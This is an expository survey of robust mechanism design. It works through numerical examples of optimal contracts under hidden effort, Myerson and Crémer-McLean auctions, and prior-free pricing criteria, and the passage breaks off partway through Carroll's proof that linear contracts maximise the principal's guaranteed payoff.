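# Robust mechanism design: linear contracts, ascending auctions and why they hold up under uncertainty

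## Why textbook-optimal contracts and auctions are fragile

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose rules when the people who will act under them know things the rule-maker does not. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's actions or reports into outcomes and payments, such as a pay scheme, an auction or a voting procedure. The designer tries to find rules under which participants who pursue their own interests produce a result she wants. Leonid Hurwicz began the field, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on the three credits the theory with helping economists identify efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures.

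Two problems have shaped the field. An employer wants to pay someone whose effort she cannot see, and a seller wants a good price from bidders whose willingness to pay is hidden. In the standard Bayesian approach to both, the designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over everything she does not know, and picks the mechanism with the highest expected payoff under that prior. By the 1980s economists had solved both problems in this sense. They learned a great deal about incentives from the solutions, but applying them requires information that an actual employer or seller rarely has, and some perform badly when that information is slightly wrong.

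### Paying for effort nobody sees

In the contracting problem, a principal offers a contract to an agent, who then chooses a costly action that affects how likely each level of output is. The principal sees the output but not the action, so she can tie pay only to output. Many models add limited liability, which means the agent's pay cannot fall below a fixed minimum, usually zero.

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give a small example. Output is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal, and the agent has three actions:

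| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate work | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hard work | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The best contract pays 3 when output is 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then nets 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 0.5 on average from hard work and 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 from moderate work. By convention he breaks ties in the principal's favour, so he works hard. She expects output worth 6, pays 2.5 on average and keeps 3.5. The contract pays nothing for an output of 1, even though she prefers it to 0, because that output is three times as likely after moderate work as after hard work.

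If hard work costs 2.01 instead of 2, the agent switches to moderate work and the principal's payoff drops from 3.5 to 2.5. She can protect herself cheaply against that error by paying 3.1 for an output of 7. A row missing from her table can hurt her more. Suppose the agent also has a free shortcut that yields 7 one time in five and 0 otherwise. At a bonus of 3.1, the shortcut is worth 0.62 to him and hard work only about 0.58, so he takes the shortcut and she keeps 0.78 on average.

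The classic general treatment is by Bengt Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*. His agent is risk-averse, so pay that swings with output is a burden to him, and the principal must compensate him for bearing it. The mechanics are easiest to see in the two-effort version that Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, sets out. The agent exerts high effort $H$ or low effort $L$, output $y$ has probability density $f(y|H)$ or $f(y|L)$ accordingly, and the principal wants high effort. If she is herself indifferent to risk, the optimal wage $w(y)$ satisfies

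$$\frac{1}{u'(w(y))} = \lambda + \mu\left(1 - \frac{f(y|L)}{f(y|H)}\right).$$

Here $u'(w)$ is the extra satisfaction the agent gets from one more unit of pay. It shrinks as pay grows, so the left side rises with the wage. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive and follow from the requirements that the agent be willing to sign and that he prefer high effort once he has signed. On the right side, only the fraction, a likelihood ratio, varies with output. If an output is equally likely under either effort, the bracket is zero and the agent gets his base pay. If it is twice as likely under high effort, the bracket is 1/2 and he gets a bonus. If it is twice as likely under low effort, the bracket is −1 and he takes a pay cut.

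The principal therefore pays for evidence of effort, and rewards good output only to the extent that it provides such evidence. Holmström (2016) showed in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that the optimal contract can as a result pay more for lower output. Suppose output clusters around two levels, one for bad times and one for good times, and effort shifts both clusters up a little. An output on the low side of the upper cluster then suggests good times and a lazy agent, while a smaller output on the high side of the lower cluster suggests bad times and a diligent agent, who is paid more.

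The shape of the wage schedule depends just as closely on the assumed distribution. In the 1979 paper, Holmström worked out the case of a repairman whose effort sets the average time a machine runs before it breaks down, with running times following an exponential distribution. In his numerical example, the repairman gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it runs for the average time, and 25/16 if it runs four times as long. This schedule bends upward, but he noted that it is easy to construct cases in which the best schedule bends downward, is straight or has two peaks.

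James Mirrlees found an even stranger case, in which output equals effort plus normally distributed noise. The ratio $f(y|L)/f(y|H)$ grows without limit as output falls, so a very low output is almost conclusive evidence of low effort. The principal can then pay a flat wage and threaten a huge penalty if output falls below a very low cutoff. Holmström explains that if the agent's utility has no lower bound, the principal can keep lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty to get as close as she likes to the result she would achieve if she could observe his effort. But she would need to know the exact probabilities of outputs that she will almost never see.

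To write the optimal contract, a principal must know the density of output under both high and low effort, at every level of output, as well as the agent's utility function and his cost of effort. She must also be sure that he has no other actions and that he shares her beliefs about output. She cannot easily learn all this from data, because if the contract works, the agent never chooses low effort and she never observes what it produces.

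Carroll observes that explicit performance pay in real contracts contains no likelihood ratios, and that the same few forms, such as a fixed share of output or a bonus above a threshold, recur in settings where there is no reason to expect similar ratios. Holmström made the same point about piece rates. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) notes that pay proportional to output is also common in sales commissions, executive pay and sharecropping. The 1979 model is still useful for explaining, for instance, why an insurer charges a deductible when the customer's care affects whether an accident happens, but it does not specify the contract an employer should write.

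### Selling to bidders whose values are hidden

In an auction, the hidden fact is each bidder's value, the most she would pay for the item. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) distinguishes two reasons why others might not know it, using a painting as an example. A bidder may enjoy the painting more or less than others do, or she may know something about its quality, such as whether it is an old master or a copy. Values are private when only the first reason applies. Each bidder then knows her own value, and learning what the others think would not change it. When bidders hold information about quality, values are interdependent. In the extreme case of common values, the item is worth the same to all of them, though none may know how much.

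In an English, or ascending, auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. With private values, bidding one's true value in a second-price auction is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.8. Her bid determines only whether she wins, because her rival's bid sets the price. If the rival bids 0.6, any bid above 0.6 earns her a profit of 0.2, and a lower bid earns her nothing. If the rival bids 0.9, she can win only by paying more than the item is worth to her. She therefore needs no beliefs about her rivals. In the English auction, she can follow an equally simple plan of staying in until the price reaches her value.

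In most auctions, bidders have no dominant strategy, so theorists analyze them using Bayesian equilibrium. Each bidder has beliefs about the others' values and follows a plan that is best on average given those beliefs, provided the others follow their own plans.

Myerson asked which auction earns the most when the bidders' values are statistically independent and the seller knows the distributions. If two bidders each have a value uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller has no use for the item, the answer is a second-price auction with a reserve price (a minimum bid) of 1/2. The reserve is 1/2 for the same reason that a seller facing a single buyer would charge 1/2. The buyer accepts a price $p$ with probability $1-p$, so expected revenue is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 1/2. With two bidders, the reserve leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time but raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12.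 The bidders keep part of the surplus because the seller cannot stop them from acting as if their values were lower.

Only the seller needs to know the distribution, in order to set that reserve. Myerson pointed out that bidders remain willing to take part and to report truthfully even if the seller has the densities wrong. An error costs the seller revenue, possibly all of it. For example, a reserve of 1/2 leaves the item unsold if nobody values it above 0.4.

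### Side bets that take the whole surplus

The textbook optimal auction depends heavily on the assumption that bidders' values are independent. According to Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Myerson ran three small examples on a computer in the late 1970s. In the first two, values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if they were public. In the third, values were independent and the seller earned less. Myerson built his theory on the third example and put a correlated one near the end of his paper as a "very strange auction".

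Carroll gives a version that is easy to check. With probability 1/2, the two bidders' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as before. With probability 1/2, a single draw sets both values. Each bidder knows her own value but not which case has arisen. The seller asks each bidder to report her value, and the bidder with the higher report wins and pays the amount she reported. A coin flip settles ties. To enter, each bidder must also accept a side bet in which she pays the seller 1 if the reports differ and receives 1 if they are identical.

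An honest bidder makes no profit on the item, since she pays exactly what it is worth to her. Her report matches the other bidder's half the time, so the bet is worth zero on average, and a risk-neutral bidder is just willing to enter. Suppose she has a value of 0.8 and reports 0.4, the lie that gains her the most on the item. She wins only if the values are independent and her rival's is below 0.4, which happens with probability 0.2, and then she gains 0.4, for an average gain of 0.08. But her report will now almost surely fail to match, so she loses 1 on the bet. Both bidders therefore report the truth, and the seller collects the higher value, which is 7/12 on average. An ordinary second-price auction without a reserve would bring in 5/12.

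Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, characterised exactly when a seller can extract the full surplus. When values are correlated, a bidder's own value affects her beliefs about the others' values, so the seller can offer a bet that is fair given her beliefs but carries a large expected loss for a bidder with different beliefs who imitates her. For Bayesian equilibrium, the condition is that no value's beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs attached to other values. In models with a fixed, finite number of possible values, nearly every correlated prior meets this condition, which suggests that bidders usually gain nothing from their private information. Theorists have disputed whether nearly every prior does so, and Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism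 Design*, showed that the answer depends on which family of priors is considered.

The more practical problem is that the sale can fail when the bidders' beliefs differ from the ones the seller assumed. Suppose each bidder puts the chance of identical values at 45 per cent instead of 50. She now expects to lose 0.10 on the bet and still expects no profit on the item, so she stays away and the item goes unsold.

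A seller who foresees an error of this size can repair the scheme. Shading gains a bidder at most 1/8 in the original example, so the bet of 1 is much larger than it needs to be. A stake slightly above 1/8, with odds slightly in the bidders' favour, would keep them honest and willing to take part, at small cost to the seller. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, prove a related general result for a seller who knows only that each bidder's beliefs lie in some set. A redesigned menu of bets can still extract the full surplus if these sets are small enough, but not if they are large enough.

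Other departures do more damage. Suppose the bidders can tell which of the two cases has arisen. If values are independent, each bidder foresees a certain loss of 1 and doesn't enter. If values coincide, both enter and each collects 1, so the seller receives 1/2 on average for the item and pays out 2. If instead each bidder observes a shared value with her own tiny error, honest reports almost never match, and nobody enters. Even when the beliefs are exactly right, there is a second equilibrium in which both bidders always report zero, win their bets and toss a coin for a free item. Myerson noticed the same flaw in his own example and showed how to remove it by changing the payments.

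A seller who tries to learn the distribution from past sales may need many observations. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2014) constructs two distributions that differ only in whether the first or the second bidder is slightly likelier to hold the higher value. If the difference is $\epsilon$, the seller needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ observations to tell them apart. Yet no single auction that bidders would willingly enter under both distributions can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal revenue under both. The paper also shows that an auction whose side bets depend on one fresh draw from the true distribution extracts the full surplus in either case, because the seller already knows that the true distribution is one of these two.

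Carroll says the economists who proved these extraction results meant them as comments on how to build models, not as practical advice. Brooks and Du attribute the difficulty to the designer not knowing which correlation holds. In their account, a bet tailored to one pattern of beliefs is of little use under another, whereas auctions that are optimal for independent values tend to do well in other settings too. Landowners and sharecroppers split harvests, and auctioneers call out rising prices, without anyone specifying a prior. Which familiar mechanisms do well without such knowledge, and why?

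## What it means for a mechanism to be robust

A mechanism is robust if it still does well when the designer doesn't know, or is wrong about, the setting in which people will use it. This definition doesn't specify what she doesn't know or how she measures success, so a mechanism can be robust by one standard but not by another.

### Robust to what

In a second-price auction with private values, bidders have a dominant strategy, so their beliefs about one another do not matter. The seller's best reserve price still depends on the distribution of values. Dominant strategies also do not prevent collusion. If two bidders have values of 0.8 and 0.7, the bidder with the lower value can agree to bid zero in return for a side payment, and without a reserve the price falls from 0.7 to zero.

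Carroll sorts the research by what the designer does not know. The designer may be unsure of people's preferences or of the actions open to them, like the employer whose table lacked the shortcut. She may be unsure of their beliefs, like the seller whose side bets failed when bidders put the chance of identical values at 45 per cent. Or she may know only a few facts about the distribution of values, such as its average and an upper bound.

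The designer may also doubt that people will play an equilibrium, and assume only that they avoid weakly dominated strategies, meaning those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if voters may rank three or more outcomes in any order, the only voting rules with dominant strategies and no randomness are, in essence, dictatorships. But even without dominant strategies, assuming that voters avoid dominated ones can be enough to rule out some bad outcomes. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many outcomes as he likes and the most approved one wins. Tilman Börgers pointed out in 1991 that if voters avoid dominated strategies, this rule, with three outcomes and a suitable tie-break, never picks an outcome that everyone would agree to replace.

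Finally, people may deal with one another outside the mechanism, through collusion or resale. If one bidder is more likely than another to have a high value, Myerson's optimal auction handicaps the stronger bidder and sometimes sells to the weaker one even when the stronger one values the item more. The weaker bidder can then resell it, and both will bid with that in mind. Carroll and Ilya Segal looked for the auction with the highest expected revenue under whichever resale procedure is worst for the seller. Their auction sometimes withholds the item, but otherwise sells it to the bidder with the highest value, who has no reason to resell.

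### Guarantee, ratio and regret

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of environments the designer considers possible, and let $\Pi(M,E)$ be her expected payoff from mechanism $M$ in environment $E$. The guarantee of $M$ is

$$G(M)=\inf_{E\in\mathcal{E}}\Pi(M,E),$$

the lowest expected payoff she can get (strictly, the highest number that her payoff never falls below). The maxmin criterion tells her to pick the mechanism with the highest guarantee. Hurwicz suggested it in 1972 for a designer without a prior, but according to a lecture by Benjamin Brooks, economists largely ignored the idea until the 2000s.

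The other two measures compare her payoff with a benchmark $B(E)$, usually what she could have earned had she known $E$:

$$R(M)=\inf_{E\in\mathcal{E}}\frac{\Pi(M,E)}{B(E)},\qquad L(M)=\sup_{E\in\mathcal{E}}\big[B(E)-\Pi(M,E)\big].$$

$R$ is the worst-case ratio, which she wants to be high, and $L$ is the worst-case regret, which she wants to be low.

Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, studied a problem in which the choice of measure matters a great deal. A seller offers one item to one buyer and knows only that the buyer's value $v$ lies between 0 and 1. If she charges a price $p$, she earns $p$ when $v$ is at least $p$, and nothing otherwise. If she knew $v$, she would charge exactly $v$, so the benchmark is $v$.

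The buyer's value could be zero, in which case no mechanism that he would willingly enter earns the seller anything. Every price therefore has a guarantee of zero, so the maxmin criterion doesn't help the seller choose between, say, a price of 0.5 and a price of 1.

The ratio does not help either. Suppose the seller draws her price at random from a density $f(p)$. From a buyer with value $v$ she earns $\int_0^v p f(p)\,dp$ on average. To earn the same fraction $r$ of every value, she needs $f(p)=r/p$, but this cannot be a probability density because its integral from 0 to 1 is infinite for any positive $r$. No other way of pricing secures a positive fraction of every value.

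Regret does give an answer. With a single price, the seller has two things to fear: the buyer's value may be just below the price, which costs her the sale, or it may be 1, in which case she charged too little. A price of 1/2 balances the two and leaves a worst-case regret of 1/2. She does better by drawing the price from the density $1/p$ between $1/e\approx 0.37$ and 1. A buyer with a value above $1/e$ then yields

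$$\int_{1/e}^{v} p\cdot\frac{1}{p}\,dp = v-\frac{1}{e},$$

so her regret is $1/e$ whatever his value. If his value is below $1/e$ he never buys, but she cannot regret losing more than $1/e$.

No policy has a lower worst-case regret. To see why, suppose the buyer's value is at least $x$ with probability $1/(ex)$, for every $x$ between $1/e$ and 1. Then no price earns more than $1/e$ on average, while the buyer's value averages $2/e$. Average regret is therefore at least $1/e$, so at least one value must produce regret that high. Bergemann and Schlag note that buyers with low valuations cannot generate substantial regret, and the seller prices them out of the market.

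If the seller knows that the buyer's value is at least 0.1, all three measures give an answer, and the answers differ:

| Criterion | Best pricing | Average revenue if value is 0.1 | If 0.5 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Always charge 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | Charge 0.1 with probability 0.30, otherwise draw from density $0.30/p$ up to 1 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Regret | Draw from density $1/p$ between 0.37 and 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

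*On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions* (2022) finds that, with several bidders, a second-price auction with a random reserve minimises worst-case regret for a wide range of assumptions about how the bidders' values are related. Regret falls as more bidders join if values are independent draws from one unknown distribution, but not if the seller allows for every joint distribution.

The ratio is more useful when the stakes are unknown. Carroll describes a 1978 model by Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro in which the agent's cost of effort is quadratic with an unknown coefficient. Suppose effort $x$ produces output $x$ and costs the agent $kx^2/2$. If $k$ can be arbitrarily large, the available surplus can be arbitrarily small, so no contract guarantees the principal a positive payoff. But if the agent receives half the output, he chooses $x=1/(2k)$ and the principal keeps $1/(4k)$, which is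 half of the $1/(2k)$ she could have earned had she known $k$. Hurwicz and Shapiro showed that no other contract guarantees a higher fraction.

A mechanism can have a guarantee without having the best one. A seller who always charges 0.05 is guaranteed 0.05 from a buyer who values the item at 0.1 or more, but that is no reason to choose 0.05. Carroll notes that explaining why linear contracts are common requires showing that they are special in some way, so it matters that their guarantee is the highest in his model, not just positive.

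Several mechanisms may share the best guarantee. In *Robust Contract Design*, Pavan considers a buyer who does not know a supplier's unit cost. She gets the best guarantee by buying the quantity that would be efficient at the highest possible cost and paying that cost for each unit, but a continuum of other schemes has the same guarantee. Drawing on joint work with Debasis Mishra and Sanket Patil, Pavan suggests shortlisting these schemes and then using a prior to choose among them. If only the distribution of costs is uncertain, the buyer follows the ordinary Bayesian rule but never buys less than a minimum quantity.

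### When the model is almost right

A designer may have a model that she broadly trusts. She then needs only local robustness, meaning that a small error in the model should cost her little. Write $E_0$ for her model, $\Pi_0$ for the best payoff under it, and $M_\varepsilon$ for a mechanism designed to tolerate errors of size $\varepsilon$. She wants the shortfall

$$\Pi_0-\inf_{E\text{ within }\varepsilon\text{ of }E_0}\Pi(M_\varepsilon,E)$$

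to vanish as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

Optimal prices often fail this test. In an example of Carroll's, a buyer's value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best price is 2, which two of the three types accept, for an expected profit of 4/3. If the middle value is really $2-\varepsilon$, that type no longer buys and expected profit falls to 2/3, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

A slightly lower price fixes this example, but a seller with several products has a harder problem. Suppose two thirds of customers value a basic version at 10 and a premium version at 12, while the rest value them at 20 and 40. Neither version costs anything to make. The best menu charges 10 and 30, for an average profit of 16.67 per customer. The high-value customers gain 10 from either version and, by convention, take the premium one. If they value the premium version at 39.9 instead of 40, they all switch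 to the basic version and profit falls to 10. Cutting both prices by the same amount does not bring them back to the premium version.

Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with Misspecified Models*, propose that the seller compute the optimal menu as if the model were right and then give back a fixed fraction of the profit on each item, so that more profitable items get larger rebates. With a 1 per cent rebate, the prices become 9.90 and 29.70. High-value customers gain 10.20 from the premium version and 10.10 from the basic one, so they still buy the premium version, and average profit is 16.50.

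A larger rebate reduces the seller's potential loss from buyers switching to less profitable items, but it also gives up more of her profit. If she misjudges each valuation by at most $\varepsilon$, she misjudges the difference between two items by at most $2\varepsilon$. With a rebate of a fraction $\tau$ of profit, an item that is less profitable by $d$ carries a rebate smaller by $\tau d$. A buyer will therefore switch to it only if $\tau d\leq 2\varepsilon$, which limits the seller's loss from switching to $2\varepsilon/\tau$. The rebate itself costs her a fraction $\tau$ of her profit. Setting $\tau$ proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ balances the two losses and makes their total of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Cutting the error to a hundredth then cuts this bound to a tenth. Carroll and Delong Meng obtained the same rate for contracts with hidden effort and showed that no scheme can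 guarantee a better one in that setting.

*Robust Monopoly Pricing* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2005) studies a seller who knows that the true distribution lies near a model distribution. If she minimises regret, her best policy is always a random price, whereas a seller who is certain of the distribution needs only one fixed price.

Some mechanisms that are not robust cannot be fixed with a small change. Suppose a buyer and a seller want to trade a good at 20 if its quality is low and at 30 if its quality is high. The good is worth 40 to the buyer in the first case and 60 in the second. Both will observe the quality, but a court cannot. John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed that the buyer report the quality and that the seller be allowed to challenge a low report. If challenged, the buyer pays a large fine and may then buy at 55, which he will do only if quality is high. The threat of a challenge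 gives him a reason to report honestly. But if each side has a tiny chance of misperceiving the quality, a seller who sees high quality and hears a low report knows that one of them is mistaken, but not which one, and becomes reluctant to challenge. The buyer then has less reason to be honest. Philippe Aghion and colleagues proved that no mechanism played in stages can achieve this pair of prices and also withstand arbitrarily small doubts of this kind.

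### Robustness to beliefs without dominant strategies

The usual way to make a mechanism robust to beliefs is to give everyone a dominant strategy, as the second-price auction does. This is sufficient, but Bergemann and Morris (2005) showed in *Robust mechanism design* that it is not necessary. Carroll combines two of their examples into one.

Agent 1 is of type $\theta_1$ or $\theta_1'$ and agent 2 is of type $\theta_2$ or $\theta_2'$. Each knows only his own type. A planner must pick one of six outcomes, which give the agents these payoffs:

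| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $a'$ | $b'$ | $c'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, type $\theta_1$ | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1, type $\theta_1'$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2, type $\theta_2$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2, type $\theta_2'$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If agent 1 is of type $\theta_1$, the planner accepts $a$ or $b$ when agent 2 is of type $\theta_2$, and $a'$ or $b'$ when agent 2 is of type $\theta_2'$. If agent 1 is of type $\theta_1'$, the planner wants $c$ when agent 2 is of type $\theta_2$, and $c'$ when agent 2 is of type $\theta_2'$.

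Suppose she asks both agents for their types and wants honesty to be a dominant strategy. Type $\theta_1$ can always get 0 by claiming to be $\theta_1'$, so she must never give him −1 for telling the truth. That forces her to choose $a$ when agent 2 reports $\theta_2$, and $b'$ when he reports $\theta_2'$. But then type $\theta_2$ will lie if he expects agent 1 to report $\theta_1$, because he gets 2 from lying and 1 from telling the truth.

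The planner can instead let agent 1 choose one of the pairs $\{a,a'\}$, $\{b,b'\}$ and $\{c,c'\}$, and let agent 2 choose an outcome from that pair. In every pair, type $\theta_2$ prefers the unprimed outcome and type $\theta_2'$ prefers the primed one. Type $\theta_1'$ therefore picks $\{c,c'\}$. If type $\theta_1$ believes that agent 2 is of type $\theta_2$ with probability $q$, he expects $3q-1$ from the first pair, $2-3q$ from the second and 0 from the third. At least one of the first two is 1/2 or more, so he picks the first pair if $q$ is above 1/2 and the second if it is below. His choice depends on his beliefs, but the planner accepts the outcome either way.

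The mechanism works because the planner accepts more than one outcome. Bergemann and Morris proved that if she has exactly one acceptable outcome for each combination of types, or can use money payments without restriction, then she can reach any goal in ex post equilibrium that she can reach under all beliefs. In such an equilibrium, each person's strategy stays best after everyone's information is revealed, provided the others follow theirs. With private values, truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium exactly when it is a dominant strategy. These results concern a planner with a list of acceptable outcomes. For a seller who wants revenue, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely found that a dominant-strategy mechanism is sometimes but not always the best she can do.

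### Wilson's doctrine, simplicity and detail

Economists often justify a preference for robust mechanisms by citing the "Wilson doctrine", named after Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize for work on auctions. In the 1987 passage they usually quote, Wilson praised game theory for analysing trading rules that everyone involved actually knows. He called it "deficient" insofar as it also treats other things as common knowledge, such as the probabilities one person assigns to another's preferences. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Wilson expected progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge".

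The "Wilson doctrine", however, usually means that a mechanism should be "detail-free", with rules that mention no probability distributions or particular forms of preferences. Carroll points out that this does not follow from the passage, and reports that Wilson agrees with the doctrine in spirit but is surprised to receive credit for it. The credit has some basis, because Wilson asked for "belief-free" trading rules in a 1985 paper, which Bergemann and Morris (2012) cite in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*. Hurwicz, though, had called for rules independent of distributions as early as 1972. In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, Wilson (2020) wrote that an auction design has to withstand variations and must not rely on the common knowledge that theorists assume in exploratory work.

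A mechanism's rules can leave out traders' beliefs even when traders need those beliefs to choose their bids. *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2013) analyses such a market, in which buyers submit bids, sellers submit offers, and the price is the highest one that clears the market. A buyer whose bid may set the price gains by bidding below her value, and to know how far below, she needs the distribution of the other traders' values and costs. The paper compares this market with a mechanism that realises every gain from trade, using payments calculated from the traders' beliefs. The simple market loses some trades, but the fraction of the gains it loses shrinks with the square of the number of traders, and in the paper's computations it can be negligible with only 8 or 16 traders on each side. The efficient mechanism can leave buyers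 who fail to trade with a loss, and may need a large subsidy.

Robustness is also different from simplicity. Carroll gives the example of a software licence, which its drafters make robust by tediously listing every contingency they can imagine. Conversely, a Bayesian model can produce a simple mechanism that works only if everyone shares the same prior. A robust mechanism may also depend on details of the setting, as the regret-minimising price above depends on the seller knowing that no buyer values the item at more than 1.

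Bergemann and Morris complain that researchers have often imposed simple rules or dominant strategies in a somewhat ad hoc way. They would rather describe the designer's ignorance properly and see whether such rules are optimal. In much of the work Carroll surveys, they are. He warns against reading too much into this, because economists find simple results more insightful and so are more likely to publish them.

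## The payoff guarantee of a linear contract

Suppose a principal knows some of the actions an agent can take but cannot rule out others. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, proved that the principal then gets the highest guaranteed payoff from a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. The short proof also shows where any contract's guarantee comes from.

### What the principal knows

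In Carroll's model, an action is a pair $(F,c)$, where $F$ is a probability distribution over output and $c\geq 0$ is the agent's cost. The model leaves out what the agent physically does, because neither party's payoff depends on it. A technology is a set of actions. The agent knows his true technology $A$. The principal knows only that $A$ contains a set $A_0$ of known actions. She considers every technology that contains $A_0$ possible and assigns no probabilities to these technologies.

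Output $y$ can be zero but not negative, and it has an upper limit. A contract is a continuous function $w(y)$ that never falls below zero, which is the limited-liability rule. Both parties are risk-neutral. Once the principal has offered $w$, the agent picks the action in $A$ that maximises his average pay minus his cost, $\mathbb{E}_F[w(y)]-c$. As before, he breaks ties in her favour. She then receives $y-w(y)$. Her guarantee from $w$ is

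$$G(w)=\inf_{A\supseteq A_0}\ \mathbb{E}_{F}[y-w(y)],$$

where $F$ is the distribution that the agent chooses when he faces $w$ and has technology $A$.

The principal must know at least one action whose expected output exceeds its cost. Otherwise, as Liu (2022) explains in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, every action the agent has might cost at least as much as it yields, and no contract could guarantee the principal a positive payoff.

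Suppose output can be 0, 100 or 200. The principal knows of one productive action, regular work, which costs the agent 25. It yields 0 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/2 and 200 with probability 1/4. Average output is therefore 100, and the surplus from regular work is 75. The agent can also stay idle, which costs nothing and yields nothing.

### From the agent's payoff to the principal's

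Suppose the principal offers the agent half of output. Regular work then pays him 50 on average and costs him 25, so he nets 25. He may have other options she doesn't know about, but he will choose one only if it nets him at least 25 on average. Since no action has a negative cost, his pay must average at least 25 whatever he chooses. She keeps as much as she pays him, so she is also guaranteed at least 25 on average.

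The general argument has the same two steps. Write $U_0(w)$ for the most that the agent can net from the known actions:

$$U_0(w)=\max_{(F,c)\in A_0}\big(\mathbb{E}_F[w(y)]-c\big).$$

Extra options cannot make him worse off. Whatever action $(F,c)$ he chooses from his true technology, it satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_F[w(y)]\ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_F[w(y)]-c\ \geq\ U_0(w).$$

Under a linear contract $w(y)=\alpha y$, the principal keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for every unit that she pays the agent. Her expected profit is therefore

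$$\mathbb{E}_F[y-w(y)]=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_F[w(y)]\ \geq\ \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,U_0(w).$$

Carroll notes that Sylvain Chassang had already used this calculation in a 2013 paper.

She cannot count on more than this. In the example, the agent might have a free action that yields 100 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. He nets slightly more than 25 from it, so he prefers it to regular work, and she also gets slightly more than 25. The guarantee of the half share is therefore exactly 25.

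To work this out, the principal needs to know that regular work yields 100 on average and costs 25, but she doesn't need the probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (Walton and Carroll, 2022) gives a version that requires even less information. Suppose a principal pays out a quarter of output and knows only that some action would net the agent at least 1,500. His pay must then average at least 1,500, and she keeps three times what she pays, so she is sure of at least 4,500 on average. She does rely on the agent to know his options and to choose among them in his own interest.

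### How the agent can game a bonus

Suppose she instead pays a bonus of 140 when output is 200, and nothing otherwise. If the agent does regular work, his pay averages 35, he nets 10, and she keeps 65, compared with 50 under the half share.

But he might also have a free gamble that yields 200 one time in fourteen and otherwise nothing. It would pay him 140/14 = 10 on average, as much as he nets from regular work, so with slightly better odds he would strictly prefer it. If he took the gamble, average output would drop from 100 to about 14, and she would keep about 4.3 on average.

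Changing the size of the bonus hardly helps. With a bonus of $b$, regular work nets the agent $b/4-25$. A free gamble on 200 matches this if it succeeds with probability $1/4-25/b$, and it leaves the principal with

$$\left(\frac14-\frac{25}{b}\right)(200-b)=75-\frac{5000}{b}-\frac{b}{4}.$$

This is largest at $b=100\sqrt2\approx 141$, where it is only about 4.3. She can do better with a lower threshold. A bonus of 58 for any output of 100 or more guarantees her about 13.4, little more than half of what the half share guarantees.

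The agent can game these bonuses because they pay a larger share of the output's value to the principal at some output levels than at others. The bonus at 200 pays nothing for an output of 100, which regular work produces half the time. A gamble that never produces 100 avoids that loss. Walton and Carroll argue that any such nonlinearity leaves room for gaming if the agent may have a wide enough range of actions. Under a linear contract, both parties' gross payoffs depend only on average output, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probabilities of different outputs while keeping the average the same.

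### Why no contract has a higher guarantee

Carroll proves that, among all contracts allowed in the model, some linear contract has a guarantee at least as high as that of any other. He starts from an arbitrary contract $w$ and constructs a linear one whose guarantee is at least as high. He can ignore any $w$ that guarantees nothing, because some linear contract clearly guarantees more. He can also ignore any $w$ that guarantees less than a contract that never pays, because the contract that never pays is itself linear, with a share of zero.

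**Finding the worst case.** The contract $w$ can be plotted as a curve on a graph with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. Each action is a point on this graph, given by its average output and average pay. This point is a weighted average of points on the curve, so it lies in the curve's convex hull, the region inside a string pulled tight around the curve. The agent will accept only points at height $U_0(w)$ or above. The principal's profit is output minus pay, so it falls as the point moves left or up. Let $Q$ be the lowest-profit point the agent would accept.

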